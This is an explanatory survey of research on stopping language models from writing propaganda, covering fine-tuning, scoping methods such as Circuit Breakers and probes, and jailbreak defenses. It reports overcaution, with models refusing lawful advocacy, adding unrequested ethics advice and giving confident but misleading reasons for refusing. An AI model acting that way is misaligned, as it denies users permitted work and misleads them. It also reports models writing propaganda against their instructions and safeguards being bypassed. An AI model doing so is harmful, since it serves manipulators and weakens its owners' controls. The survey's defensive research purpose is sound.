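Ordinary campaign material uses these techniques too. *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media* (2025) trained a model to detect them and applied it to Facebook advertisements from the 2022 Australian federal election. A block trained to recognise these techniques would probably stop a candidate's staff from writing advertisements. The translation experiment did not have this problem, because the German sentences in the demonstrations made the target prompts easy to distinguish from English film reviews.

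### An experiment on propaganda

A direct test would start with prompts like those Goldstein and colleagues used, which contained several articles from documented propaganda campaigns and the main point of a new article. The experimenter should train the block on some campaigns and test it on others. Otherwise the model might learn only to avoid certain subjects, such as the war in Ukraine.

A writing task has no single answer to suppress, so the experimenter would also have to choose what the model should write instead. A refusal would be easy to recognise, but a neutral article on the same subject would be more useful to an honest user, though harder to evaluate.

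The non-target tasks should include writing newspaper editorials, campaign speeches and charity appeals, each with its own demonstrations, because these are the tasks a block on propaganda is most likely to damage. Some of these texts should argue for the same claims as the propaganda, so that the model can't pass the test by reacting to the subject alone. Classifying film reviews could remain as a check for wider damage, but it can't show whether the block distinguishes propaganda from honest persuasion.

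People would need to judge each text without knowing which model wrote it. They should record whether it is propaganda, and separately whether it is a refusal, a neutral article or nonsense. An automatic detector could then classify a larger sample, provided it agrees with the human judges. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) checked their detector this way in *When Agents Persuade*, and human annotators agreed with it on 90 of 100 articles in one batch and 93 of 100 in another. Experimenters would have to repeat this check on the guarded model's output, because a detector trained on fluent news articles may misjudge broken text.

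Finally, the experimenter should ask for the same articles in plain words, without examples, both before and after training the block. The table shows how to tell from this zero-shot control what the block affects.

| Prompt | Block affects only demonstrations | Block affects the task itself |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda, with demonstrations | fails | fails |
| Propaganda, on request | unchanged | fails |
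| Editorials and speeches, with demonstrations | unchanged | unchanged |
| Editorials and speeches, on request | unchanged | unchanged |

In their translation experiment, Si and colleagues tested the guarded model only on the equivalents of the first and third rows, using classification instead of related writing tasks.

The test would need far more than 100 items per task. Suppose the block raised the share of editorials the model refuses from 2% to 5%, which would affect many customers of a popular service. With 100 editorials for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, so the experimenter could easily miss the increase. With 1,000, it would be about 0.8 points, and the increase would be easy to detect.

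The control also requires a model that writes propaganda on request before the block. If safety training already makes the model refuse most of these requests, a low score after the block is weak evidence that the block worked. In that case, the experimenter could run the control on a version of the model without safety training.

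## Can fine-tuning stop a model from writing propaganda on request?

Jose and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to answer requests for propaganda with neutral articles, and the share of its articles that counted as propaganda fell from 77% to 10%. An automatic detector classified the articles, so the result depends on how well software, or anyone, can recognise propaganda.

### What counts as propaganda

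The study uses the definition from Jowett and O'Donnell's (2015) textbook *Propaganda & Persuasion*, which calls propaganda a "deliberate, systematic attempt to shape perceptions, manipulate cognitions, and direct behavior" in a way that serves the propagandist's aims. They describe persuasion as interactive and intended to satisfy both sides.

Under this definition, propaganda does not have to be false or deceitful. Jowett and O'Donnell give the example of *The Battle of Midway*, a film that John Ford made for the US Navy during the Second World War. The film was neither, and audiences knew where it came from, but Jowett and O'Donnell class it as propaganda because Ford designed it to vilify the enemy and encourage patriotism. They also count advertising campaigns as propaganda.

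Other scholars define propaganda differently. Jacques Ellul thought nearly all biased messages were propaganda, even when the bias was unconscious. Leonard Doob, who had defined the term in 1948, wrote in 1989 that a clear-cut definition was neither possible nor desirable. Terence Qualter's 1962 definition, listed in the University of Illinois' *What is Propaganda?*, would cover a campaigner's letter to a newspaper, because it includes any deliberate attempt to change other groups' attitudes through communication and so get a desired reaction.

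Disinformation is narrower than propaganda because it has to be false or misleading, and fact-checkers can test it. The two overlap, and *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (2020) describes propaganda techniques as the means of conveying disinformation. But propaganda can also consist of carefully chosen facts, or of claims that nobody can check. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Russian campaigns asserting that Ukraine cannot win the war. That is a prediction, so a model that refused only false statements would still write it.

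Most of these definitions depend on who is speaking and why, which an article's text may not reveal. Researchers who want to detect propaganda automatically have therefore mostly settled on looking for rhetorical techniques, which can be found in the text.

### How well people agree on techniques

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists 18 propaganda techniques drawn from earlier lists of 7 to 69 items. Jose and colleagues' results cover five of the 18.

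| Technique | What the writer does | Example from Da San Martino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Uses words with strong emotional force | "a lone lawmaker's childish shouting" |
| Name-calling | Gives the target a label that readers hate or admire | "Bush the Lesser" |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Makes something seem bigger or smaller than it is | "the best of the best" |
| Appeal to fear | Stirs up anxiety about the alternative | "stop those refugees; they are terrorists" |
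| Flag-waving | Plays on national or group feeling | "entering this war will make us have a better future in our country" |

Da San Martino and colleagues included only techniques that a reader can judge from the article alone. They left out card stacking (presenting only the facts that favour one side) because spotting it requires other sources. This is a serious gap, since Jose and colleagues themselves describe cherry-picked facts as typical of propaganda. A calm, one-sided article could mislead readers without using any technique on the list.

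Even trained people often disagree about where a text uses propaganda techniques and which ones it uses. Da San Martino and colleagues had professional annotators mark up 451 news articles, with two people working separately on each, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The two pairs of annotators scored 0.30 and 0.34 on which passages contained a technique, and 0.24 and 0.28 when they also had to name the same technique. Most disagreements arose because one annotator had missed a passage. When the annotators later discussed their work with a third person, they kept 53% of the passages that only one of them had marked.

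Later projects report higher agreement figures, such as an average of 0.6 in *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) and 0.535 for English in *ProBel* (2026). These figures measure how well each annotator matched the final, agreed labels, which is an easier test than comparing two people who worked alone. By the same measure, Da San Martino and colleagues' annotators averaged about 0.63, so there is little sign that agreement has improved since 2019. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025), three people labeled tweets and agreed moderately on broad categories and less on specific techniques.

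People's politics also affect what they label as propaganda. In preliminary experiments, Da San Martino and colleagues found that ordinary annotators were unlikely to call a text propaganda if they agreed with it. If a model's owner trained a block on such labels, it could end up stopping mainly the propaganda that the annotators disliked.

### Training a detector

Jose and colleagues built one detector to classify whole articles and another to count techniques. Both used RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often adapt for classification.

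The article detector's examples of propaganda and ordinary news came from Da San Martino and colleagues' collection and from QProp, a set of about 51,000 articles. QProp labels articles by outlet, so everything from a website with a reputation for propaganda counts as propaganda. Jose and colleagues didn't trust these labels, so they had people read 500 of the articles, half of them from propaganda outlets. They kept the 481 on which two readers agreed, and only 135 of those were propaganda. At least 96 of the 250 articles from propaganda outlets were therefore ordinary news.

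The finished detector had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are propaganda with the share of all propaganda that the detector finds. The score may overstate how well the detector recognizes propaganda, because 72% of the propaganda examples came from the first collection and 96% of the other articles came from QProp. A detector could score well partly by learning to tell the two collections apart.

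A better test compares the detector's labels with people's judgments of articles written by a language model. Three annotators read a sample of 200 articles by Llama 3.1 without seeing the detector's labels, and they agreed closely with one another. One of them read all 200, found no propaganda that the detector had missed, and judged that 13 of the 85 articles it had flagged were not propaganda.

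People agreed well about whole articles but poorly about techniques, probably because Llama had written each article as either extreme propaganda or neutral news. Few articles would have resembled an angry newspaper editorial, which is the sort of text people would disagree about.

The technique detector is less reliable. Its F1 score for identifying exact phrases was only 0.30, so Jose and colleagues had it classify whole sentences, which raised the score to 0.82. They dropped a sixth technique, casting doubt on someone's credibility, because the detector's labels didn't match people's labels closely enough. Its errors on the other techniques show how ordinary the language of propaganda can be. It mistakenly flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing" as loaded language, and a message about praying for "our state" after an earthquake as flag-waving.

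### Asking three models for propaganda

Jose and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to extract the main claim from each of 1,000 news articles. Some claims were contentious and others were dull, such as the claim that Bahrain was ready to welcome more workers from the Philippines. They had three models write articles based on these claims, some as propaganda and some as neutral news.

| Model | Classified as propaganda when asked for propaganda | Classified as propaganda when asked for neutral news |
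|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |

GPT-4o wrote propaganda when asked, but its predecessor GPT-4 refused the same request, as did OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o's articles were more emotional than the human-written originals, with about three times as much flag-waving and four times as many appeals to fear.

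The figures for neutral news show how often the detector may be raising a false alarm. Some of the flagged articles could have been slightly slanted. Llama's flagged articles averaged 2.6 techniques, compared with 2.2 in its other neutral articles, but the difference for Mistral was too small to be statistically reliable.

Before training anything, Jose and colleagues tried using a system instruction, which is a standing instruction that a company gives its model for every conversation. Theirs told GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda. When they made the same requests again, 99% of the articles were still propaganda, and they concluded that users can easily override such instructions. They tested one instruction on a model from 2024, so the result may not apply to current models. Companies still use system instructions. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*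 (2026), the company trains Claude to treat political views even-handedly and reinforces this with instructions in every conversation on its website.

### Training a model to write neutral articles

Jose and colleagues fine-tuned only one model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They already had a human-written article for each of the 1,000 claims, but DPO and ORPO need pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To complete the pairs, they had Llama write a propaganda version of each neutral article and a neutral version of each propaganda article. The neutral article in each pair was the preferred answer, and the propaganda article was the rejected one. SFT used only the preferred articles.

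The two articles in a pair made the same basic claim, so the model had to learn the difference in style and couldn't reduce its loss just by avoiding certain subjects. Jose and colleagues also varied the wording of the requests and tested the trained models on claims from 250 new articles, using a wording that was not in the training data.

| Training | Articles classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
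|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| SFT | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

All three methods worked, and the reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Jose and colleagues call ORPO the most effective. Its lead over SFT on the share of propaganda is only 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3, so the two could be equally good on that measure, but its lead on techniques is statistically significant.

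DPO left a clearly larger share of articles judged to be propaganda than SFT or ORPO did, although it left slightly fewer propaganda techniques than SFT. Jose and colleagues don't explain DPO's weaker result. It may arise because DPO's loss depends only on how much more likely the preferred article becomes relative to the rejected one, whereas SFT and ORPO train the model directly to write the preferred article.

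The remaining 10% may not be propaganda at all. The detector had flagged 14.4% of the neutral articles that Llama wrote before any training, so rates of 10% and 14% are no higher than its usual false-alarm rate. A human check supports this reading. Two annotators judged 50 articles by the ORPO model without knowing their source, and one called a single article propaganda while the other called none. If 10% of the articles had been propaganda, a random sample of 50 would have contained about five.

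The technique counts need more caution because they are per article, not per word. Jose and colleagues don't give the length of the trained models' articles, and a model that wrote less would use fewer techniques. They also don't say whether these articles were any good, and a reader might judge a dull or confused article not to be propaganda.

### Two things the experiment did not test

Jose and colleagues asked for propaganda explicitly, and none of their prompts included examples of the task. Their experiment therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning would stop a model from writing propaganda when the prompt contains three propaganda articles and a new claim, like the prompts Goldstein and colleagues used with GPT-3.

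By contrast, Si and colleagues' translation experiment did not include a score for translation on request. Together, the two studies show that training can block propaganda on request and translation from demonstrations. Neither tested propaganda from demonstrations, which was the original worry. Running Goldstein and colleagues' prompts on the ORPO model would be an easy first step.

Jose and colleagues also did not measure how the training affected other tasks, whether similar ones such as writing editorials, campaign speeches and charity appeals, or unrelated ones such as summarising. In Si and colleagues' comparison, SFT and DPO damaged performance on permitted tasks, so good results on other tasks can't be taken for granted.

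In the training pairs, every preferred article was neutral news and every rejected one was biased and emotional, so a model could learn either to avoid propaganda or to avoid taking sides. Both would produce the same results on the 250 test claims, but a model that learned to avoid taking sides would be useless to a charity that wanted a moving appeal for donations. Including honest persuasive writing among the preferred answers might help the model learn the difference.

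### Newer models

Models varied widely in their compliance with such requests long before this study. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues asked ten models for news articles supporting false stories, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. People rated the articles from seven of the models. Of those seven, only Falcon tended to oppose the stories, often by refusing to write the article.

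Compliance still varies widely between models in 2026. Each week, Quelle and colleagues collect new claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed media, keep those that would do the most harm if people believed them, and ask models to write social media posts promoting them. They count a model as complying if its post leaves the claim at least as harmful as it was. As a control, they also asked for posts about 50 harmless political facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The table shows some of their results from July.

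| Model | Complied on state-media claims | Complied on harmless facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 63% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 91% |
| Ministral 14B | 91% | 96% |

The company that made a model matters more than the model's size. Mistral's three Ministral models each complied at least 87% of the time, and they often invented details that made a claim worse. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but never made a claim worse, and it removed most of the harm from about a third of its posts. Newer models aren't always stricter, since Claude Opus 5's predecessor complied only about 3% of the time.

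The three Claude models were the most resistant to state propaganda, but some of that caution carried over to harmless requests. They failed to write a plain post about an uncontroversial fact almost a third of the time. Not all of these failures were refusals. Haiku often added unrequested advice about journalistic ethics, which the grading software counted as weakening the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely failed on harmless facts, but it promoted roughly three to five times as many of the state-media claims as the Claude models.

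Low compliance doesn't always come from a concern about harm. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote 96% of the harmless posts but only 18% of those stating well-documented facts critical of China, such as the violent suppression of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, wrote 88% and 24%, respectively. A content filter run by Kimi's maker, Moonshot, stopped 55 of the 200 prompts about China. Quelle and colleagues can't generally tell whether a refusal comes from training or from a filter, so their figures describe whole services and can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

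Models also differ in how often they refuse requests that name a manipulative technique. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to respond to claims with one of three fallacies: changing the subject, attacking the speaker, or pointing to somebody else's wrongdoing. GPT-5.5 refused 53% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 47%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 almost never refused. The wording of the request affected refusals far more than the claim did. When Claude complied, it nearly always named the fallacy it was using, which warns the user but not the people who later read the text.

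Companies have had better results in their own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time in simulated conversations with people running influence operations. It also tested whether models could plan and run such a campaign by themselves. Its latest models refused nearly every task with training and safeguards in place, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks without the safeguards. Like a LoRA adapter, the protections therefore suppressed the ability without removing it.

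### Refusing honest political writing

A model that avoids propaganda can easily avoid politics too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, Claude 3 Haiku (2024) declined to write a persuasive email encouraging atheism because it didn't create content that "could be considered propaganda". An older Llama model refused to draft a tweet in favour of legal abortion. Both requests were for ordinary advocacy, which is lawful in most democracies.

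Such refusals have become less common. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each and found fewer refusals than in a similar exercise in 2024. Seven of the eight were still more likely to argue a position in the abstract than to write a social media post for it. The companies may have made the models more likely to refuse requests for text that looks ready to publish. This would hinder propagandists, but also local campaigners, who need the same kind of text.

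The most detailed evidence concerns criticism of governments. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments around the world. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of those about countries that restrict it, although the Board sent every request from Australia. For example, Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but not against the king of Thailand, according to an Associated Press report that PBS published as *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026).

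This pattern is nearly the reverse of what a block on propaganda should produce. Such a block is meant to hinder governments that manipulate the public, but here the models refused to help critics of the most repressive governments. The Board could not establish the cause, which might be the training data, the alignment fine-tuning, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. It used only a few prompts, and some of the models, such as Claude Opus 4, were already more than a year old.

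The models' own explanations didn't help establish why they refused. Some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then criticised the leaders of freer countries. The Board warns that users may believe such reasons because the models state them confidently. An owner who wants to know why a model refuses has to run controlled comparisons. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes removing the political content from a prompt and checking whether refusals fall. If they do, the model may have been reacting to the politics rather than to any harm.

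Honest requests for political writing are presumably much more common than requests for propaganda, so even a modest rate of mistaken refusals can block more honest requests than propaganda. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 requests for political writing come from propagandists, and that a block stops 90 of them. If it also refused 14% of the honest requests, the rate that the Board found for freer countries, it would block 1,386 of them. At 2%, it would block 198, more than twice the number of propaganda requests it stopped.

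An owner therefore needs to measure both kinds of error together, which Jose and colleagues did not do. Anthropic's election test does this by pairing 300 harmful requests, such as those for election misinformation, with 300 legitimate ones, such as those for campaign material. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of the 600 requests and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Those figures are hard to reconcile with how the Claude models handled harmless facts in Quelle and colleagues' test, even allowing for the different models and scoring methods. Anthropic chose its own prompts, and clear examples of misinformation and campaign material are easier to tell apart than a columnist's attack on Ukraine and the same paragraph from a fake think tank.

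## Is it easier to list the permitted tasks and refuse the rest?

Many companies use a general language model for one narrow purpose. Amazon says its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping (called Rufus until May 2026), runs partly on Claude Sonnet. That model can also write essays, code and opinion articles, which shoppers don't need. With an approach researchers call scoping, a company can have its assistant answer questions about shopping and refuse everything else, rather than block other tasks one by one.

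The research agenda *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* distinguishes permitting only listed tasks from removing chosen abilities one at a time. An important argument for listing permitted tasks is that it can prevent failures nobody anticipated. For example, the owner of a shopping assistant doesn't have to define propaganda or collect examples of it to block it, because only shopping tasks are permitted.

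The most thorough test of scoping comes from Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, a study from IBM. In the version published in 2026, they define a scoped model as a function $f$ that gives an ordinary answer to any request $q$ in the permitted set $D$ and a refusal, written $\bot$, to any other:

$$f(q)\in R\ \text{ if } q\in D,\qquad f(q)=\bot\ \text{ if } q\notin D$$

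Here $R$ is the set of ordinary answers. Answers to permitted requests must also stay good. A safety-trained model should refuse a small minority of possible requests, whereas a scoped model should refuse the great majority.

A list of permitted tasks is little use to the owner of a general assistant. The list would have to include speeches, editorials and charity appeals, and a model that may write editorials can write propaganda that counts as one. Some narrow services have this problem too. A company that sells sentiment analysis can't use such a list to stop customers from labelling one political group's tweets, because labelling tweets is what the service is for.

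### Six ways to scope a model

Yunis and colleagues sorted their prompts into ten kinds of task, including judging sentiment, detecting toxic language, summarising, writing stories, continuing dialogues and working out the result of a described function. In each experiment, they permitted some kinds, trained the model to refuse others and kept the rest for testing. They normally used 2,048 permitted and 2,048 refused prompts, and tested each kind on 256 new prompts. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and IBM's Granite-7B, all of which already followed instructions.

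They compared six methods:

- **System instruction.** The instruction tells the model to answer only requests related to the permitted tasks and otherwise to say "I cannot answer that." The other five methods also use this instruction.
- **SFT.** The model trains on correct answers to permitted requests and on the fixed refusal for the others.
- **DPO.** For permitted requests, the correct answer is the preferred one and the refusal is the rejected one. For other requests, it is the reverse.
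- **Probe.** A small separate network reads the model's internal representations of the prompt and decides whether to let the model answer. The model itself doesn't change.
- **Circuit Breakers.** Training disrupts the model's internal representations of refused tasks.
- **SFT followed by Circuit Breakers.**

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, designed the fifth method to stop harmful output. Yunis and colleagues adapted it to scoping with two losses. Let $r(x)$ be the original model's representation of a prompt $x$ at certain layers, and $r'(x)$ the representation after training. For a permitted prompt $x_a$ and a refused prompt $x_r$, the losses are

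$$\mathcal{L}_a=\lVert r(x_a)-r'(x_a)\rVert_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_r=\max\big(0,\ \cos(r(x_r),r'(x_r))\big)$$

The first loss keeps representations of permitted tasks where they were, much like ICLGuard's utility loss. The second pushes representations of refused tasks away from their original direction. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if the original representation is (3, 4), then (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with it, while (4, −3) has a cosine of 0 and incurs no loss. Without the maximum, training would continue until the new vector pointed in the opposite direction, and a later layer could recover the original by reversing its sign.

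The total loss is a weighted sum of two losses, and the weights change during training. In Zou and colleagues' schedule, nearly all the weight is on disruption at first, and the two losses count equally by the end.

Circuit Breakers avoid a difficulty that ICLGuard had with translation, where Si and colleagues had to choose which words to suppress. They use examples of the unwanted task instead. Zou and colleagues sometimes removed the harmful request from a training example and kept the harmful answer, so that the model would learn to break off such answers however a user asked for them. An owner could do the same with propaganda articles, but would also need to include honest editorials as examples of writing to preserve.

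In Zou and colleagues' tests, Mistral-7B complied with 57.8% of plain harmful requests before the training and 4.9% after it, with almost no loss on tests of general ability. However, when Yunis and colleagues asked their scoped model for a letter to the user's younger self, it repeated "words" and "TV" over and over rather than politely refusing. A customer would know that something had gone wrong but not that the request was not allowed. The owner could have software detect the repetition and show a message instead.

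### Refusing tasks that were not in the training

A model scoped to shopping, for example, has to refuse kinds of task it never saw in training, because nobody can collect examples of everything outside shopping. In one Mistral-7B experiment, Yunis and colleagues permitted six kinds of classification and generation task and trained the model to refuse two others: applying a described function and solving maths word problems. The table shows how often the model refused under each method.

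| Method | Permitted requests | Refused kinds seen in training | Unseen kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System instruction | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| SFT | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| SFT, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The model trained with SFT refused unseen tasks less often than the untrained model given the same instruction. It seems to have learned to refuse mathematics and functions and answer everything else, rather than to answer only the permitted tasks. An owner who tested it only on the kinds of request used in training would have seen a score of 95% and missed the problem.

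The probe was best at refusing unseen tasks, but it also refused almost one in five permitted requests, which is too many for a system that serves customers. SFT raised the model's score on the permitted tasks from 0.25 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it trains on correct answers, while Circuit Breakers left the score at 0.25.

Only two of the ten kinds of task, question answering and general requests such as asking for a recipe, were left to serve as unseen ones. The results differed considerably between these two, so the averages may not hold for a third. The boundary between permitted and refused tasks was also unclear in places. For example, a letter to one's younger self is close to the story writing that the experiment permitted, so a model that wrote one would not obviously be wrong.

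### Why the variety of refused examples matters

Yunis and colleagues also reversed the experiment, permitting the functions and maths problems and training Mistral-7B to refuse the other six kinds. The unseen kinds were the same two as before. When the model was trained to refuse six kinds instead of two, refusals of unseen tasks rose from 28% to 52% for SFT, from 54% to 78% for DPO and from 79% to 96% for Circuit Breakers. The probe improved only from 91% to 93%.

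The permitted tasks also changed, and recipes are easier to tell apart from maths problems than from stories, so variety may not account for the whole improvement. But Yunis and colleagues found the same pattern when they permitted only sentiment analysis and gradually added kinds of refused task. SFT overtook Circuit Breakers as the variety increased. They kept the total number of refused prompts constant, so the gain came from the added variety. In other tests, most methods worked well with as few as 128 examples.

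If every refused example is about mathematics, a model can get them all right by recognising mathematics. Recipes, poems and legal questions have little in common except that they are not permitted, so a model trained to refuse all of them is more likely to learn what is permitted.

Blocking a task in a general assistant requires examples that represent an unlimited number of tasks to preserve, whereas scoping requires examples that represent an unlimited number of tasks to refuse. ICLGuard used stand-in prompts for the tasks to preserve, and its side effects shrank when those prompts were more varied. Examples of tasks to refuse are much easier to find, since almost any public collection of requests will contain thousands that have nothing to do with shopping. When the examples leave a gap, a block damages something customers use, while a scoped model answers something it should have refused.

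Scoping can also permit one task and refuse others of the same kind, which may help with the political tweets. Yunis and colleagues permitted a single sentiment task and trained the model to refuse other sentiment tasks. Every method except the system instruction worked well. When they left the other sentiment tasks out of the training, the methods based on Circuit Breakers worked best.

They nonetheless advise starting with SFT or a probe, because varied examples are usually easy to get and Circuit Breakers are hard to tune. Small changes in the number of training steps could make Circuit Breakers' results fluctuate wildly, and the best layers to disrupt differed from model to model.

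### Changes near the end of the prompt

To see how the methods work, Yunis and colleagues compared Mistral-7B's representation of each token before and after training. SFT and DPO changed the representations only near the end of the prompt, while Circuit Breakers changed them throughout.

A likely reason is that SFT and DPO compute their loss only on the answer, so switching to refusal just before the answer begins is enough. The Circuit Breakers loss directly penalises keeping the old representation of the prompt.

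In a prompt with 16 demonstrations, nearly all the tokens belong to the demonstrations. If SFT leaves their representations almost untouched, the model still identifies the task, and the block depends on a late change that has to outweigh the demonstrations. Circuit Breakers could disrupt those representations directly. Yunis and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why Circuit Breakers held up better against their attempts to bypass the restrictions, although no method came close to perfect.

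There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. First, Yunis and colleagues cut all the prompts to the length of the shortest one, keeping the end, before they averaged the changes, so their comparison doesn't cover the early part of a long prompt, where most demonstrations would be. Second, a late change can be powerful. When Chen and colleagues added one refusal example to prompts full of harmful demonstrations, it worked far better at the end than at the start.

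The study's ordinary prompts stated a task in words and gave an input, with no demonstrations. One supplementary test placed a single worked example before the request, far fewer than the 16 that Si and colleagues used. The main results therefore don't show whether a scoped model would refuse to translate after reading 16 translations. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* lists resistance to relearning from the prompt among its requirements. For example, a model scoped against bioterrorism should stay unhelpful even when a user supplies relevant papers.

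### Learning from permitted examples alone

An owner could avoid choosing examples of text to refuse by using a gate that learns only from permitted text. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built one in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, and it doesn't change the model. It uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal representation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as company earnings or software updates.

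For each text, the gate averages the features over all the tokens and keeps the ten strongest at each layer. From the permitted texts, it learns how often feature $i$ at one layer goes with feature $j$ at the next, which gives a probability $p_\ell(j\mid i)$. A new text then gets a score at each layer $\ell$:

$$a_\ell=\operatorname*{mean}_{i,\,j}\left[\log\frac{1}{p_\ell(j\mid i)}\right]$$

The mean covers all 100 pairs that combine a feature $i$ kept at the previous layer with a feature $j$ kept at layer $\ell$. The score is high when a text produces combinations that were rare among the permitted texts, and the gate refuses texts whose average score is too high.

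Shaheen and Mendelson measured how often a text from outside the permitted domain scored higher than a permitted one, where guessing would give 50%. On Gemma-2 2B, a model with 2 billion weights, the gate ranked the outside text higher 92% to 98% of the time when the permitted texts were newsgroup posts and the others came from very different collections, such as film reviews. Comparing the model with a fine-tuned copy raised this to more than 99%. But when the task was to tell one news topic from three others, the gate was right 88% to 98% of the time, against 73% to 82% for the comparison with the fine-tuned copy.

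The gate did worst on a collection with 150 narrow kinds of request, from banking to car repair, where it scored 74%. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse for distinctions this fine. Even with a good score, a gate can refuse many permitted requests. To catch 95% of the film reviews, the gate would have had to turn away 62% of the permitted newsgroup posts.

Some of the gate's mistakes came from unclear boundaries between topics. When business news was the permitted topic, most of the technology articles it let through were about technology companies' earnings. Such borderline cases would be much more common for a gate meant to separate propaganda from editorials.

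Demonstrations would affect this gate differently from SFT. If a prompt has 16 demonstrations of 50 tokens each and a new input of the same length, the new input makes up about 6% of the tokens being averaged, so the gate's decision would depend mostly on the demonstrations. That helps when they show a forbidden task, but a user could hide a short forbidden request among long permitted text. The probe in Yunis and colleagues' study also averages over tokens, so it probably has the same strength and weakness.

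Other recent work tries to make the scope adjustable. *Steering to Say No* (2026) takes models that accept both images and text and alters their internal activity so that they refuse questions outside a chosen subject. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) limits how much of a model's internal computation a request can reach, and the owner can reverse the limit without retraining.

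### System instructions on stronger models

The system instruction did poorly in Yunis and colleagues' tests, but those tests used small models. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models with more detailed instructions. Its 21 assistants included one for a bank and one for medical appointments. Each assistant's instruction described its role, listed permitted and forbidden requests, and gave examples of proper answers and refusals. The off-topic requests were multiple-choice exam questions.

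| Model | Permitted requests answered | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 25.5% |

By 2025, an instruction alone was enough to keep the best commercial models from answering plain off-topic questions. Most models, including GPT-5, did much worse on questions disguised to look relevant. An exam question is also easy to recognise as off topic for a bank's assistant. GPT-4o had a harder task when it was instructed not to write propaganda and did so anyway, because it had to refuse one kind of article while remaining free to write others.

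Llama-3.3-70B improved greatly when Lei and colleagues followed the user's message with a reminder to focus on the system instruction. It then refused 98% of plain off-topic questions and still answered 98% of permitted ones. This is further evidence that the end of a prompt has a strong influence. But the same reminder reduced the share of permitted requests that Gemma-3-27B answered from 74% to 37%.

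Reasoning before answering often made models worse at refusing off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, five of them refused fewer plain off-topic questions, and the other two refused more.

### Demonstrations alongside a system instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how demonstrations interact with the wording of a safety instruction. They compared an instruction that gave the model a role, beginning "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant," with one that gave it the task of providing helpful, accurate and safe responses. They then added either three harmless exchanges, such as a question about the capital of France, or three refusals of harmful requests. The table shows the share of safe responses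 to disguised harmful requests, without and with the harmless exchanges.

| Model | Role instruction | Task instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-7B | 94.9% → 99.2% | 96.0% → 94.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8% → 99.8% | 93.1% → 97.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 95.5% → 95.1% | 92.7% → 83.0% |
| Qwen-7B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 96.5% → 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 90.8% → 85.8% | 77.4% → 72.5% |

The harmless exchanges strengthened the role instruction by up to 4.3 percentage points and weakened the task instruction by up to 21.2 points. With the three refusals, the role instruction gained at most 4.5 points.

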